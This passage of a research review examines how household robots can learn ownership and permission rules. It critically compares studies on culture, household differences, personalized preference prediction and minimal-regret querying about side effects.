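The system can also learn the rules themselves. If somebody says "Don't, that's Casey's!", the remark contains an ownership claim, a prohibition on this object, and a reason that applies to Casey's other things. If people only allow or forbid actions on particular objects, the system starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything. It then adds conditions until the rule covers the forbidden object and as few allowed ones as possible. When somebody later allows what a rule forbids, the system looks for a narrower version of the rule that covers the exception and subtracts that version from the original rule.

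People can also state a rule outright, and the system narrows the rule if it contradicts earlier examples. Tan and colleagues reason that "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it".

If a prohibition doesn't fit the robot's rules, the rules may be wrong or the robot may have misjudged who owns the object. The system revises its rules only if more than 10% of people's permissions conflict with them. Otherwise it keeps the rules and updates its estimates of ownership.

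### A letter, a magazine and a napkin

Suppose Ruth and Omar share a flat, and three things are lying on the table. The robot already has a rule against throwing away anything that belongs to somebody. It has estimated who owns what (the numbers are invented):

| Object | Ruth's | Omar's | Somebody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Letter | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Napkin | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

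If Ruth's and Omar's chances are independent, the last column is 1 − (1 − Ruth's)(1 − Omar's). They have set the robot to obey the rule when that number is above 0.5. When told to clear the table, the robot leaves the magazine, throws away the napkin and reaches for the letter.

Omar says, "Don't throw that away." Under the rule, throwing away an owned letter is always forbidden, so the probability that the letter is Omar's rises from 0.30 to 1 × 0.30/0.44, or 0.68. The probability that it is Ruth's rises from 0.20 to 0.20/0.44, or 0.45. These add up to more than 1 because the letter could belong to both. The formula doesn't include who spoke, though most people would take Omar's protest as a strong hint that the letter is his.

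Now suppose the robot knows the magazine is Ruth's, the letter is Omar's and the napkin is nobody's, but has no rule yet. Omar forbids it to throw away the letter, and somebody says the napkin can go. "Throw nothing away" is wrong because the robot may throw away the napkin. "Throw away nothing of Omar's" and "throw away nothing that belongs to anyone" both fit, so the robot needs to know whether it may throw away the magazine. The general rule fits better if Ruth forbids it, and the rule about Omar's things fits better if she allows it.

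Ruth may have meant only that magazine. But if the robot had already adopted the general rule, it might exclude all her belongings from that rule, and her letters would lose their protection because she had finished with a magazine.

### When somebody else claims it

Tan and colleagues filmed what happens when a second person claims an object. One of the researchers, Xuan, stops the robot, Baxter, from throwing away a red object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!", and Baxter leaves the other red objects alone too. Then Jake arrives and tells Baxter to throw away one of Xuan's objects. Baxter refuses and apologizes. Jake claims that the object is his alone and repeats the order, and Baxter throws it away.

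The robot had learned to protect Xuan's things, but it stopped counting the object as Xuan's after Jake claimed it. If Jake had claimed it without excluding Xuan, the system would have recorded joint ownership, and the rule would presumably still have applied. Nobody asked Xuan in either case. The two-year-olds in the experiments accepted claims in much the same way, and *Exploring the first possessor bias in children* describes children of that age as "notorious for their outlandish ownership claims". A home robot should probably check with the earlier owner before it does anything irreversible because of a newcomer's claim.

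The video is a laboratory demonstration with a few objects on a table. The measurements come from a simulation with 20 colored blocks and three people who each owned five. The system had to learn not to throw away anyone's blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red ones.

When the system had certain information about who owned each block, its rules predicted 99.5% of permissions correctly if it was given permissions for every block, 94.5% if given them for half the blocks, and 78.7% if given them for a quarter. With uncertain information about ownership, the figures were 88.9%, 84.2% and 76.1%.

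Tan and colleagues compare these results with a system that allows everything, which would score 58.3%. A system that forbids throwing anything away but allows everything else would be harder to beat. It would score about 75%, since 15 of the 20 blocks had owners and each of the other two rules covered about a quarter of the blocks. So when given a quarter of the permissions, the system they tested learned little more than which action people usually forbid.

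In another test, the system had to throw away every block that the rules didn't protect, learning the rules as it went. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a system that allows everything. When the task was to collect the blocks instead, the figures were 6.3 and 8.75. A trainer corrected every mistake immediately, which in a home would require somebody to watch the robot. The researchers also placed each person's blocks close together, which resembles a row of desks more than a shared kitchen.

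### Borrowing, watching and asking

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't represent rules that involve time, such as rules about borrowing. Hashimoto and colleagues address part of this problem by trying to tell owners from borrowers. In a simulated home with three family members and 34 objects, they gave a language model each person's role and occupation and a history of who had used what. The model scores how likely each person is to own each object. A calibration step called conformal prediction then uses a cut-off to select a set of plausible owners, which should include the true owner at least 80% of the time. If the owner is still uncertain, the robot asks.

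The system identified the exact set of owners for 98.8% of the objects. Naming the last person to use each object got 58.8% right, and naming the most frequent user got 64.7%. However, the system asked an average of 28.4 questions about the 34 objects. Without questions, it got 57.4% right, less than either simple method, so its advantage came from asking.

In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) have a robot patrol and watch people to learn who owns what, so that it doesn't have to ask. The system treats drinking from a mug as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it or standing nearby, and it can also classify an object as shared or its owner as unknown. It correctly answered every ownership question about one simulated day in an office, and the researchers also tried it in a real office. They obtained everyone's consent because the stored data could identify people. A robot at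 home would have to watch guests too, and it would collect the kind of information about routines that bothered people in the counter vignette.

In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the robot sees through the user's smart glasses and asks about an object while the user is handling it, for instance whose cup it is and what they drink from it. Of 18 participants in a simulated home, 11 preferred this to answering questions afterwards or deciding for themselves what to teach. Some said the questions interrupted them.

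All three systems use ownership mainly to find the right mug. They don't test what the robot may do with a mug once it knows whose it is, which is the other half of Tan's problem. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' social behavior, includes rules about how to use objects, and a robot fails if it takes an object it needs out of someone's hand. But the robot receives the household rules beforehand, so the test can't show which rules people have.

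### What recent surveys ask

Young children judge touching worse than looking, but recent academic studies of household robots and privacy have asked mostly about looking and listening. In *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 450 people scenarios drawn from a pool of 50, all set in homes, and asked how concerned people would be about the data a robot collected and what the robot should do afterwards. In the scenarios that include private papers, the robot sees the papers but doesn't pick them up or put them away.

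Ten language models answered the same questions. Their answers generally agreed poorly with people's, and they tended to choose the options that protected privacy most. Han and colleagues found, in contrast, that models neglect privacy, but their models had to choose between privacy and other values, such as safety. A model may protect privacy when a question is about data and still give it up when it conflicts with a task, such as mopping up a spill.

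In *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) brought 36 people from 15 American households into a laboratory living room. Each household marked on its own floor plan where a robot could go, then designed privacy features for the robot. People wanted to close rooms at certain times of day and to control who could see stored recordings. A map like this could keep the robot out of the study, but it doesn't cover what the robot may do with the housemate's box once inside.

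Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) mention in *Is it always watching?* that a mobile robot could tamper with household objects. The scenarios in their 19 interviews varied who the robot was for and whether it served education, medicine or therapy, but none was about handling belongings.

In the largest recent poll, by the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026), 48% of 1,159 people could imagine having a humanoid robot at home. The poll also asked which tasks a robot could help with, but these questions are broader than which belongings it may handle. Someone who would welcome help with the laundry might still not want the robot to go through the pockets.

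## How do answers differ between cultures?

A company that sells the same household robot in several countries needs to know whether people in those countries would object to the same things. Much of the evidence so far, including the answers about Hank and the flowers from another vase, comes from Americans. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, put the same household dilemmas to people in the United States and China. They did not ask about damage. Their closest questions were whether a robot may burst into an occupied room and whether it may look up payment details that nobody gave it.

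### Ten norms in fifteen dilemmas

Li and colleagues started with ten norms from earlier research that might govern a robot at home. They do not claim the list is complete.

| Norm | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Safety | Protect people from danger |
| Consideration | Consider people's feelings |
| Privacy | Protect people's privacy |
| Security | Keep sensitive information safe |
| Efficiency | Finish the task efficiently |
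| Compliance | Obey social rules |
| Command | Follow the owner's commands |
| Accommodation | Adapt to what people are doing |
| Honesty | Tell the truth |
| Loyalty | Serve the owner's interests |

None of the ten norms on the list deals with property. A robot's choice to leave the housemate's box alone would have to fall under a broader norm, such as privacy or compliance. Han and colleagues later used the same list to sort the actions in RobotValues, so their results can't show separately how much weight models give to property.

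The researchers wrote 15 scenarios in which two or three norms conflict. Each scenario gave the robot two or three options, 39 in all, and each option represented one norm. Participants rated every option separately, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could approve of two incompatible options.

The scenarios' details varied at random. In one scenario, the robot overhears that a dinner guest may be allergic to the food. The allergy is slight or severe, the guests are friends or family, and either the owner or the robot is serving the dish. Each participant read only one of these eight versions.

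The researchers kept 301 responses from the United States and 435 from China after removing careless and unfinished ones. They wrote the survey in English, had it translated into Chinese, and checked the translation by translating it back.

### The bathroom door and the payment details

In the scenario closest to intrusion, a pipe bursts or a fire breaks out while the owner is in the bathroom. The robot can barge in or knock first. Americans gave barging in an average of 5.35 and knocking 4.32. Chinese participants gave barging in 4.56 and knocking 4.79. (These averages seem to include a version set in a bedroom.)

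In the scenario closest to a question about means, the robot is ordering groceries and doesn't know how the owner wants to pay. It can ask or check the purchase history. Both groups preferred asking, but the Chinese participants minded the lookup less, rating it 4.47 compared with the Americans' 3.72.

Li and colleagues give averages by country for ten of the 39 options. The last column shows the effect size, the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with the rater's country.

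| Situation | The robot… | US | China | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, owner in the bathroom | Barges in | 5.35 | 4.56 | 3.9% |
| | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 1.5% |
| Groceries, payment method unknown | Asks the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 | 5.2% |
| | Looks it up | 3.72 | 4.47 | 3.7% |
| Guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupts to tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 | 5.7% |
| | Does nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39.0% |
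| Person approaching on the wrong side of a hallway | Keeps to the right | 2.65 | 3.34 | 4.1% |
| | Moves over to accommodate them | 5.61 | 4.64 | 8.8% |
| Someone asks about an outfit | Judges it honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 | 4.8% |
| | Is tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10.0% |

Most of these effects are small. Country accounts for 3.9% of the variation in ratings of barging in, so nearly all the disagreement is between people in the same country. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen American participant would rate barging in higher than a randomly chosen Chinese participant only about six times out of ten.

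The kind of emergency mattered more than the country. People were more willing to have the robot barge in for a fire than for a burst pipe (effect size 10.3%). Information about the emergency would therefore help a robot decide more than information about the country would.

In both scenarios the privacy at stake belongs to the robot's owner, who could have given permission in advance. The answers don't show what either group would think if the robot burst in on a housemate or paid with the housemate's card.

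### Different order or different strength?

Two groups can prefer different options, or they can prefer the same option to different degrees. In the groceries case, both groups rated asking above looking up, Americans by 2.25 points and Chinese participants by 0.88. A robot that always asked would therefore do what both groups preferred.

On the outfit question, Americans preferred honesty, while Chinese participants preferred tact only when the outfit belonged to the owner or a friend. For a stranger's outfit, Chinese participants also preferred honesty, rating it 5.61 and tact 4.47. A robot set to be tactful in every case for the Chinese market would therefore go against their preference when the outfit is a stranger's.

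Li and colleagues also describe the bathroom answers as a reversal, with Americans preferring that the robot barge in and Chinese participants preferring that it knock. The Chinese preference is only 0.23 points, and they report no separate test of it. If people's ratings of the two options were unrelated, the margin of error would be about 0.25 points, so the Chinese participants may have had no preference on average. Both groups rated both options above 4, the middle of the scale, so knocking and then walking straight in would probably have satisfied most people.

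A difference in degree can still change what a robot is allowed to do. If a developer let the robot do anything with an average rating above 4, the robot could look up payment details in China (4.47) but not in the United States (3.72), although both groups would rather it asked. The same would apply to whether the robot may push the box.

### The guest with the allergy

American and Chinese participants differed by far the most on the allergic guest. Both groups thought it best for the robot to tell only the owner. But Americans almost unanimously rejected doing nothing, rating it 1.66 on average, while Chinese participants rated it 4.21 on average, higher than interrupting the conversation.

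Li and colleagues classify doing nothing as obeying a social rule, because interrupting people at the table is bad manners. This would make the gap a difference in norms. However, the option in the scenario's full text reads only "The robot should do nothing", and people could agree with that for other reasons. For example, the researchers themselves suggest that food allergies are less common in Asian countries and that people there take them less seriously.

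If so, the two groups may share the norm that a host must warn a guest of serious danger, and disagree only about whether an allergy is a serious danger. A company that mistook this for a difference in norms might sell a robot in China that doesn't warn a guest with a peanut allergy that the food contains peanuts, even though the allergy is just as dangerous there.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by using a vignette that tells every respondent the guest could stop breathing within minutes. If the gap then shrank, much of it came from differences in belief. Comparing the severe and slight versions of the scenario would be a rougher test, but Li and colleagues don't report their results separately.

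The same problem would affect questions about damage. Someone who lets a robot put a wet pan on a wooden table may not care about the table, or may not know that water marks wood.

### Could something other than culture explain the gaps?

The Chinese participants averaged 30.9 years old and the Americans 40.6. About 64% of the Chinese participants were women, compared with 51% of the Americans. The published comparisons don't adjust for either difference.

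The extra women can't explain much, since even a one-point difference between men and women would shift the gap between the countries by only 0.13 points. Age could matter more. To account for the whole gap on barging in, approval would have to rise by about 0.8 points with every ten years of age. Within the American sample, this would mean a correlation of about 0.5 between age and rating, which is remarkably strong for this kind of question. Age may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. On the allergy question, the American answers hardly varied, so a steady effect of age can't be steep enough to explain the gap.

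The recruitment is harder to assess. The Americans came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the Chinese participants from a similar website, Wjx.cn. Each person received a dollar for a survey of about 15 minutes, and that payment may have attracted different sorts of people in the two countries. A newer survey, *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), recruited more comparable groups. Its final sample of 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan was similar in age and gender, and the researchers used the same panel company in both countries, as well as email and social media. However, they studied whether people accept a cleaning robot's presence in public and did not measure views on damage.

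People in some countries are also more likely to choose extreme answers or to agree with whatever a survey says, as Gelfand and colleagues (2011) point out in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*. The Chinese averages in the table all lie between 3.34 and 5.35, while the American ones run from 1.66 to 5.97. If Chinese participants avoided the ends of the scale, their preferences would look weaker than the Americans' even if the two groups felt the same. This could account for a good part of the differences in degree, including the one about payment details, but it would not make people prefer tact to honesty.

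A translated question also may not measure the same thing as the original. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that scores from two language samples are not directly comparable without at least a weak form of this equivalence, which researchers call measurement invariance. The usual test checks whether answers to several questions on the same topic are related in the same way in each group. Li and colleagues' survey used only one rating for each robot action, so it does not allow that test.

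The researchers reported only the six scenarios they considered most informative. The other nine may show smaller differences, or none, so the table is not evidence that Americans and Chinese people disagree about most of what a robot does at home.

### Tight and loose cultures

Li and colleagues explain some of their results with a theory about how strongly societies enforce their norms. In this theory, a culture is tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if its norms are weaker and it is more tolerant. Gelfand and colleagues measured tightness by asking 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003 to rate six statements, including "People in this country almost always comply with social norms".

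Tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan and averaged 6.5. China scored 7.9 and the United States 5.1. Tight nations tended to have faced more threats, such as crowding, food shortages, disease and territorial conflict. Gelfand and colleagues think these threats create a need for strong rules, although they note that the influence probably runs both ways.

On this account, people in a tight culture should care more that a robot follows conventions. Chinese participants were more favorable to knocking and to keeping to the right in the hallway. Li and colleagues conclude that robot software should give such norms more strength, and penalize violations more heavily, for Chinese users than for Americans.

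This goes well beyond the evidence. On average, Chinese participants still disagreed with keeping to the right when somebody was coming the other way. The researchers also needed other explanations for other results, attributing the tact about outfits to the importance of face in China and the silence at the dinner table partly to beliefs about allergies. They add that the Chinese participants seemed to see robots as more autonomous, while the Americans seemed to see them as machines that should obey.

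That last idea does not extend easily to the rest of East Asia. For *Cultural Design of Domestic Robots* (2012), Lee, Sung and two colleagues asked 20 South Koreans and 20 Americans to draw their ideal home robot. The Koreans often wanted to keep control, and some drew a remote control or buttons on the robot's torso. The Americans emphasized autonomy, and five of them wanted the robot to learn their habits. This pattern is the opposite of the one in the China survey, though the samples were tiny and the task was quite different.

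China and the United States differ in tightness, wealth, housing, allergies and experience with robots. Any of these could explain a gap in the answers, and comparing only two countries makes it hard to rule any of them out. A test of the tightness theory would need many countries, or at least a measure of how tight each participant considers their own surroundings.

The scores also don't divide neatly into East and West. Norway (9.5) scored tighter than China, and Hong Kong (6.3) scored looser than Britain (6.9). China's score comes from 235 people in Beijing, about half of them students. Only 13% of the variation in individual answers was between nations, so a country's score is a poor guide to any one household in it.

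### Ninety societies and no living rooms

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a much larger survey by Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, shows which differences hold across many countries. It collected answers from 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviors are in ten situations, from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). The behaviors include arguing, singing, eating and using a mobile phone, and the situations include a funeral, a library and a bus.

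Norms varied far more between situations than between societies, and people nearly everywhere ranked the 150 combinations in roughly the same order. In the bathroom scenario, too, the kind of emergency mattered more than the country.

The differences that did appear were related to what the researchers call individualistic morality, which is how much weight people give to protecting individuals compared with holding a group together. One question used to measure it asks whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Average scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and ratings were 0.28 points higher for each additional point of individualistic morality. The predicted difference between those two countries is about 0.9 points on the six-point rating scale. The association remained after the researchers accounted for wealth.

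More individualistic societies were relatively strict about behavior that people considered inconsiderate, such as laughing out loud in a library, and relatively relaxed about behavior that people considered merely vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that such societies can be seen as looser, but that how loose they are about a behavior depends on what people find wrong with it.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to adjust a robot with a single setting for cultural tightness. Pushing a housemate's box aside is presumably inconsiderate rather than vulgar, so a society that is relaxed about swearing in the park might be no more forgiving about the box. That is an extrapolation, though, because none of the 15 behaviors affects anyone's belongings, none of the situations is a room in one's own home, and people rather than robots perform all the behaviors.

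The samples were not representative. More than half the participants were students, and the average age was 27. The researchers tested whether their nine questions about morality measured the same thing in each society (measurement invariance). This held only in part, so they advise caution in comparing societies.

They also compared their results with answers Gelfand and colleagues had collected twenty years earlier. Norms had changed little, though people had become more accepting of crying and of listening to music on headphones, and less accepting of flirting and arguing. Surveys of how people should behave may therefore stay useful for decades. Opinions about household robots will probably change faster, since few respondents had lived with a robot more advanced than a robot vacuum.

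### Sixty-four countries and no participants

RobotValues covers 64 countries, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better source on culture than a survey of two. The World Values Survey asked about people's circumstances and values, but the profiles that RobotValues bases its scenes on include only the circumstances.

The profiles are well suited to making scenes more varied, which is how Han and colleagues used them. They drew people within each country using the survey's weights, so the mix of profiles resembles the population. However, a cultural sample also needs an answer from each person.

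Making up more profiles would reduce the margin of error but would not correct the language model's bias. In a hypothetical example, 40% of people in a country would let a robot move a guest's coat, but a language model playing people from that country says yes 65% of the time. With 100 profiles, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. With 10,000 profiles, it would shrink to about 1 point, but the result would still be 25 points too high.

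Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, had language models answer World Values Survey questions as people from ten countries and compared the results with the human answers. Telling a model which country to imagine moved its answers in the right direction, but not far enough. The simulated people also resembled one another much more than real people do. This is a serious fault for a household robot, because it hides disagreements that the robot will have to deal with.

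The researchers got better results when they described each imaginary person's values, based on a real respondent's answers, and then widened the spread of the simulated answers to match that of human answers. The method therefore still depends on surveying people in each country. It improves estimates for populations but not for individuals, and nobody has shown that it works for questions about robots.

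*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) also compares a model's answers in a given role, such as a Chinese Buddhist, with those of real people who fit the description. Using RobotValues to study culture would require the same kind of check, with people from at least some of the 64 countries choosing among the robot's actions.

### Does anyone compare how much damage is acceptable?

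None of the studies cited here compares cultures on how much damage a household robot may do. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) covers 50 studies of culture and robots, many of them about trust, appearance, or how close a robot may come to a person. The reviewers warn that varied methods and small samples make the findings hard to generalize. Komatsu and colleagues asked Americans and Japanese people whether a robot may cause a miner's death, but not about household damage.

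A comparison of damage across cultures would have to avoid some of the problems described above, and measuring damage in money would add another. Suppose researchers asked people in two countries how much compensation a neighbor would want for damage to a freshly painted front door. A lower amount in one country might mean that people there care less about their doors, or only that they earn less.

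Ratios within each country would be easier to compare. In the American data on Hank, painting the inside of the door cost about twice as much as painting the outside. If the inside cost six times as much in another country, that would suggest people there object more strongly to somebody opening the door, whatever they earn.

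## How do answers differ between households, and how can a robot learn one home's rules?

Rules differ between homes, and people in the same home can disagree about them too. A robot can learn the rules from whoever sets it up if the household mostly agrees, but otherwise it has to keep track of each person's rules separately.

### Nine homes with a robot vacuum

The closest evidence on agreement within a household comes from research on robot vacuum cleaners. In *People's Perception of Domestic Service Robots*, Fink, Bauwens and Mubin (2011) followed nine households through their first two weeks with a Roomba, using 18 interviews and a questionnaire that people filled in three times. They concluded that members of a household share a specific opinion of the robot, even if they have had different experiences with it. This is their interpretation, not a measured rate of agreement.

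Fink (2014), in *Dynamics of Human-Robot Interaction in Domestic Environments*, followed the nine households for six months and analyzed ratings from 15 people, a very small sample for measuring agreement. If every household contributed at least one rater, there were only six additional raters to compare with someone in the same home.

The ratings do hint, though, that people who live together had fairly similar overall impressions of the robot. After six months, three households had adopted it, two had rejected it, and four used it occasionally. Adopters' overall impression averaged 6.2 out of 7, occasional users' 4.5 and rejecters' 3.8. The published test statistic implies that these groups account for about 80% of the variation in overall impressions, compared with about 14% expected by chance. Everyone in a home belongs to the same group, so impressions within a home must have differed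 fairly little. But the groups account for only about 3% of the variation in ratings of the robot's intelligence.

Some of this agreement is a selection effect, because households that liked the robot kept using it. Fink also interviewed the members of each household together, which is a poor way to find out whether they disagree. Younger children seem to have adapted their ratings to their parents'.

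The thesis describes a real case of collateral damage, in which the Roomba got stuck in the leaf of a large plant on its first run in one home and damaged it. The mother shouted at the robot and called it "mean", and Fink thought she had already rejected it at that point. The household stopped using it after two weeks, although the home was physically ideal for it. The mother was also convinced that nobody else could clean as well as she did, so the household might have stopped using the robot even if it hadn't damaged the plant.

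Other homes had rules that a floor plan would not show. A woman with expensive Persian carpets ran the robot only in her tiled kitchen because she feared it would leave marks. Another kept it out of her painting room because it disturbed the mood. Fink also observed that people who live alone can rearrange their home for a robot fairly easily, but people who live with others need everyone's agreement first.

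### Splitting the variation into shares

To say how much households matter, a researcher has to separate their effect from everything else that moves a rating. One way is to write each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + S + C + H + P + E

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and S is the number of points the situation adds or subtracts. C is the effect of the country, H is the effect of the household compared with others in its country, and P is the effect of the person compared with others in the household. E is the remainder.

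In this invented example, two people in each of four homes rate two things a robot might do, from 0 (never acceptable) to 10 (always acceptable).

| Home | Country | Push a box aside | Open a closed door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 and 9 | 4 and 3 |
| 2 | A | 6 and 5 | 4 and 3 |
| 3 | B | 7 and 6 | 5 and 4 |
| 4 | B | 7 and 6 | 1 and 0 |

The average of all 16 ratings is 5. Pushing the box averages 7 and opening the door averages 3, so S is +2 or −2. Country A averages 5.5 and country B averages 4.5, so C is +0.5 or −0.5. In each country, one home averages a point above the national average and the other a point below, so H is +1 or −1. In each home, the first person averages half a point above the home's average and the second half a point below, so P is +0.5 or −0.5.

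For the first person in home 1 and the closed door, the terms add up to 5 − 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5. That person's actual rating is 4, so E is −1. Each term's variance is the average of its squared values, and in a balanced example like this one, the variances add up to the total variance, 6.5.

| Term | Variance | Share | What a large share would mean for a robot maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 4 | 62% | Good perception and one set of rules for everybody would go a long way |
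| Country | 0.25 | 4% | The robot needs different factory settings in each country |
| Household | 1 | 15% | Somebody should set the robot's general caution in each home, and any member could do it |
| Person | 0.25 | 4% | The robot has to recognize whom an action affects |
| Remainder | 1 | 15% | The robot has to learn particular rules one by one, unless the answers are simply inconsistent |

Home 1 is the most relaxed of the four, but its members are stricter about the door than their general attitude would predict, perhaps because a closed door there means somebody is working. A robot with one caution setting per home would miss this exception. Both people in home 1 have the same remainder, −1, which indicates a household rule. In real data, E would also contain personal quirks and careless answers. A researcher can tell the three apart only by questioning several people in each home and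 repeating some of the questions.

Existing surveys can estimate some of the shares. The survey of Americans and Chinese people gives a country share for particular robot actions. The survey of 555 scenarios can separate differences between situations from differences between people, because each participant rated many scenarios. But most surveys include only one person per home, so they can't separate H from P. If only the first person in each home above had answered, we couldn't tell whether home 1 as a whole is relaxed or just that person.

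This gap matters for how a robot should be set up. In the example, H makes up 1 of the 1.25 points of variance between people in the same country, so one person's general attitude is a good guide to that of the person they live with. If H were 0.25 and P were 1, it would be a poor guide, yet a survey of one person per home could give the same results in both cases. Fink's study includes several people from some homes, but they rated a robot vacuum as a whole, not a range of things it might do. To estimate every share, a survey would need to question at least two people per home, separately, about the same vignettes in several countries.

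### Predicting what one person would say

StARS, the system by Ozbey and colleagues that predicts each person's rating, contains part of this sum. It has an offset for the rater and another for the scene, but none for the household or the country. It then adds a term for individual taste, using a method from film recommendation. A streaming service can guess what someone will think of a film from the opinions of people who liked the same other films. In StARS, raters take the place of viewers, and they judge robot actions in living-room scenes from MannersDB+. In its basic form, the prediction for rater *u*, scene *i* and action *a* is

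*ŷ* = *b* + *b*ᵤ + *b*ᵢ + Σⱼ *p*ᵤⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ *r*ₐⱼ

where *b* is the general level, *b*ᵤ and *b*ᵢ are the two offsets, and *p*, *q* and *r* are short lists of numbers that describe the rater, the scene and the action.

In this invented example, each list has two numbers, the first roughly about noise and the second about crowding. A scene in which someone is reading in a half-full room has (1, 0.5), and vacuuming has (−1.5, −0.5). A rater who hates noise has (1, 0.2), so the last term is 1 × 1 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 × (−0.5), or −1.55. A rater who minds crowding more has (0.2, 1), so the term is −0.55. If the offsets add up to 4, StARS predicts 2.45 for the first rater and 3.45 for the second.

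Training adjusts the numbers, which have no preset meaning, until the predictions fit the known ratings. Two people who rated scenes alike end up with similar numbers, so one person's ratings help predict how the other would rate scenes that only the first has judged. The full version also uses a description of the scene, such as where people are standing, which helps when a person has given few ratings.

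Ozbey and colleagues compared StARS with models that use only the scene and therefore predict the same score for everyone. On MannersDB+, the best of these had a typical error of 1.26 points on the five-point scale, and adding StARS reduced it to 1.09. The correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.57. Squaring those correlations suggests that the scene alone explains about 10% of the variation in ratings and StARS about 32%. So individual differences are large and partly predictable, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

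StARS helped less on SocNav1, a dataset in which 12 people judged how a robot moves around others. It raised the correlation to 0.94, from 0.92 for the best scene-only model. Perhaps people largely agree on when a robot comes too close, but disagree more on whether it should be vacuuming at all. The quality of the ratings may also differ, since SocNav1 raters gave an average of 773 ratings each, compared with 21 in MannersDB+.

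Some of the improvement on MannersDB+ may be less useful than it looks. The rater's offset *b*ᵤ captures how high a person's scores are in general. It is the same for every action, so it can't change which action the system ranks first for that person, although it can change whether an action passes a fixed threshold. The comparison doesn't separate the gain from this offset from the gain from modeling the person's taste.

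The test also hid individual ratings at random, so the system usually had other ratings from the same person, covering about 17 scenes on average. If each scene included all nine actions, that is roughly 150 scores, far more than most people would give a new robot. The test doesn't show how well StARS would predict the ratings of someone new, or of a second household member after learning from the first. But accuracy improved fastest with the first ratings, and Ozbey and colleagues suggest that a robot in use could learn from corrections and interruptions instead of questionnaires.

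*Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) tested corrections with 12 participants and a robot arm that packs objects. The robot placed an object, the participant corrected the placement, and the researchers rearranged the other objects to see whether the robot could apply the correction again. It could, because it stored the correction as a relationship, such as "3 cm from the fragile object", which still applies after the fragile object moves. Participants gave corrections either through a remote human expert or by speaking to a simple voice system, which did about as well as the expert in two of three tasks.

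Kotapati and colleagues also list forbidden objects and areas among residents' preferences, but they did not test these. A direction and a distance can record where a glass should stand, but not a rule such as "don't open the box unless I'm at home".

### How much do people want to leave to the robot?

A robot that has not learned a rule can always ask, but people may not want to answer questions about everything. Their wish to stay involved seems to depend on the risk. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) described four versions of the same household robot to 21 people:

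- One is fully autonomous and can start chores on its own.
- One learns from the user's demonstrations and then works alone.
- A professional from outside the household steers one remotely.
- The user steers the last one.

Participants ranked the four robots for six tasks. The researchers had tested eight tasks but dropped two that people found confusing. For the low-risk tasks, watering plants and bringing in the mail, people preferred the two robots that work alone. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often wanted to steer the robot themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer it, and one participant wrote, "I only trust myself here". The fully autonomous robot ranked last for these two tasks.

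Participants also rated their sense of agency, or how much they would feel in control, on a five-point scale. The researchers' statistical model predicts ratings of 3.4 for the robot that the user steers, 2.5 for the one that the user has taught, and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one. The last two both act alone, so the difference between them comes from who decided how they should act. People may therefore be more comfortable with a robot that follows their own household's rules than with one that follows the manufacturer's, even if it asks them nothing during the task.

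The sample was small, with 18 women and three men, all between 18 and 34. The high risks were to health, so the rankings don't show how much control people want when a robot might break a vase. None of the four robots worked alone until it reached a difficult step and then stopped to ask. A robot that did this might have appealed to people who trusted neither the robot nor their own steering. Yang and colleagues suggest studying robots that change their level of autonomy according to the situation.

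### Working out which questions to ask

A home contains too many objects for a robot to ask about each one. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how a robot could find the few questions that matter. The robot sorts the features of a home, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet, into those it may change, those it must not change, and those whose status is unknown. It does not change a feature in the third group until the user permits it.

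In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a carpet, which the robot would dirty. On each of the next two routes, the robot moves a different box and then opens a door. A slower route goes around all the boxes but still goes through the door. There is also a third box and another closed door, but no sensible route involves either.

The robot finds this out by planning. It first plans the best route as if it may change anything. That route dirties the carpet, so the robot adds the carpet to its list. It then plans again with the carpet off limits, which adds the first box and the door. It continues until no new features appear. The final list contains the carpet, two boxes and one door, and the robot never needs to ask about anything else.

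It may still have more questions than the user has patience for. If the user will answer only about *k* features, the robot picks the set *Q* with the smallest worst-case regret:

R(*Q*) = max [V(*Q*′, *F*) − V(*Q*, *F*)]

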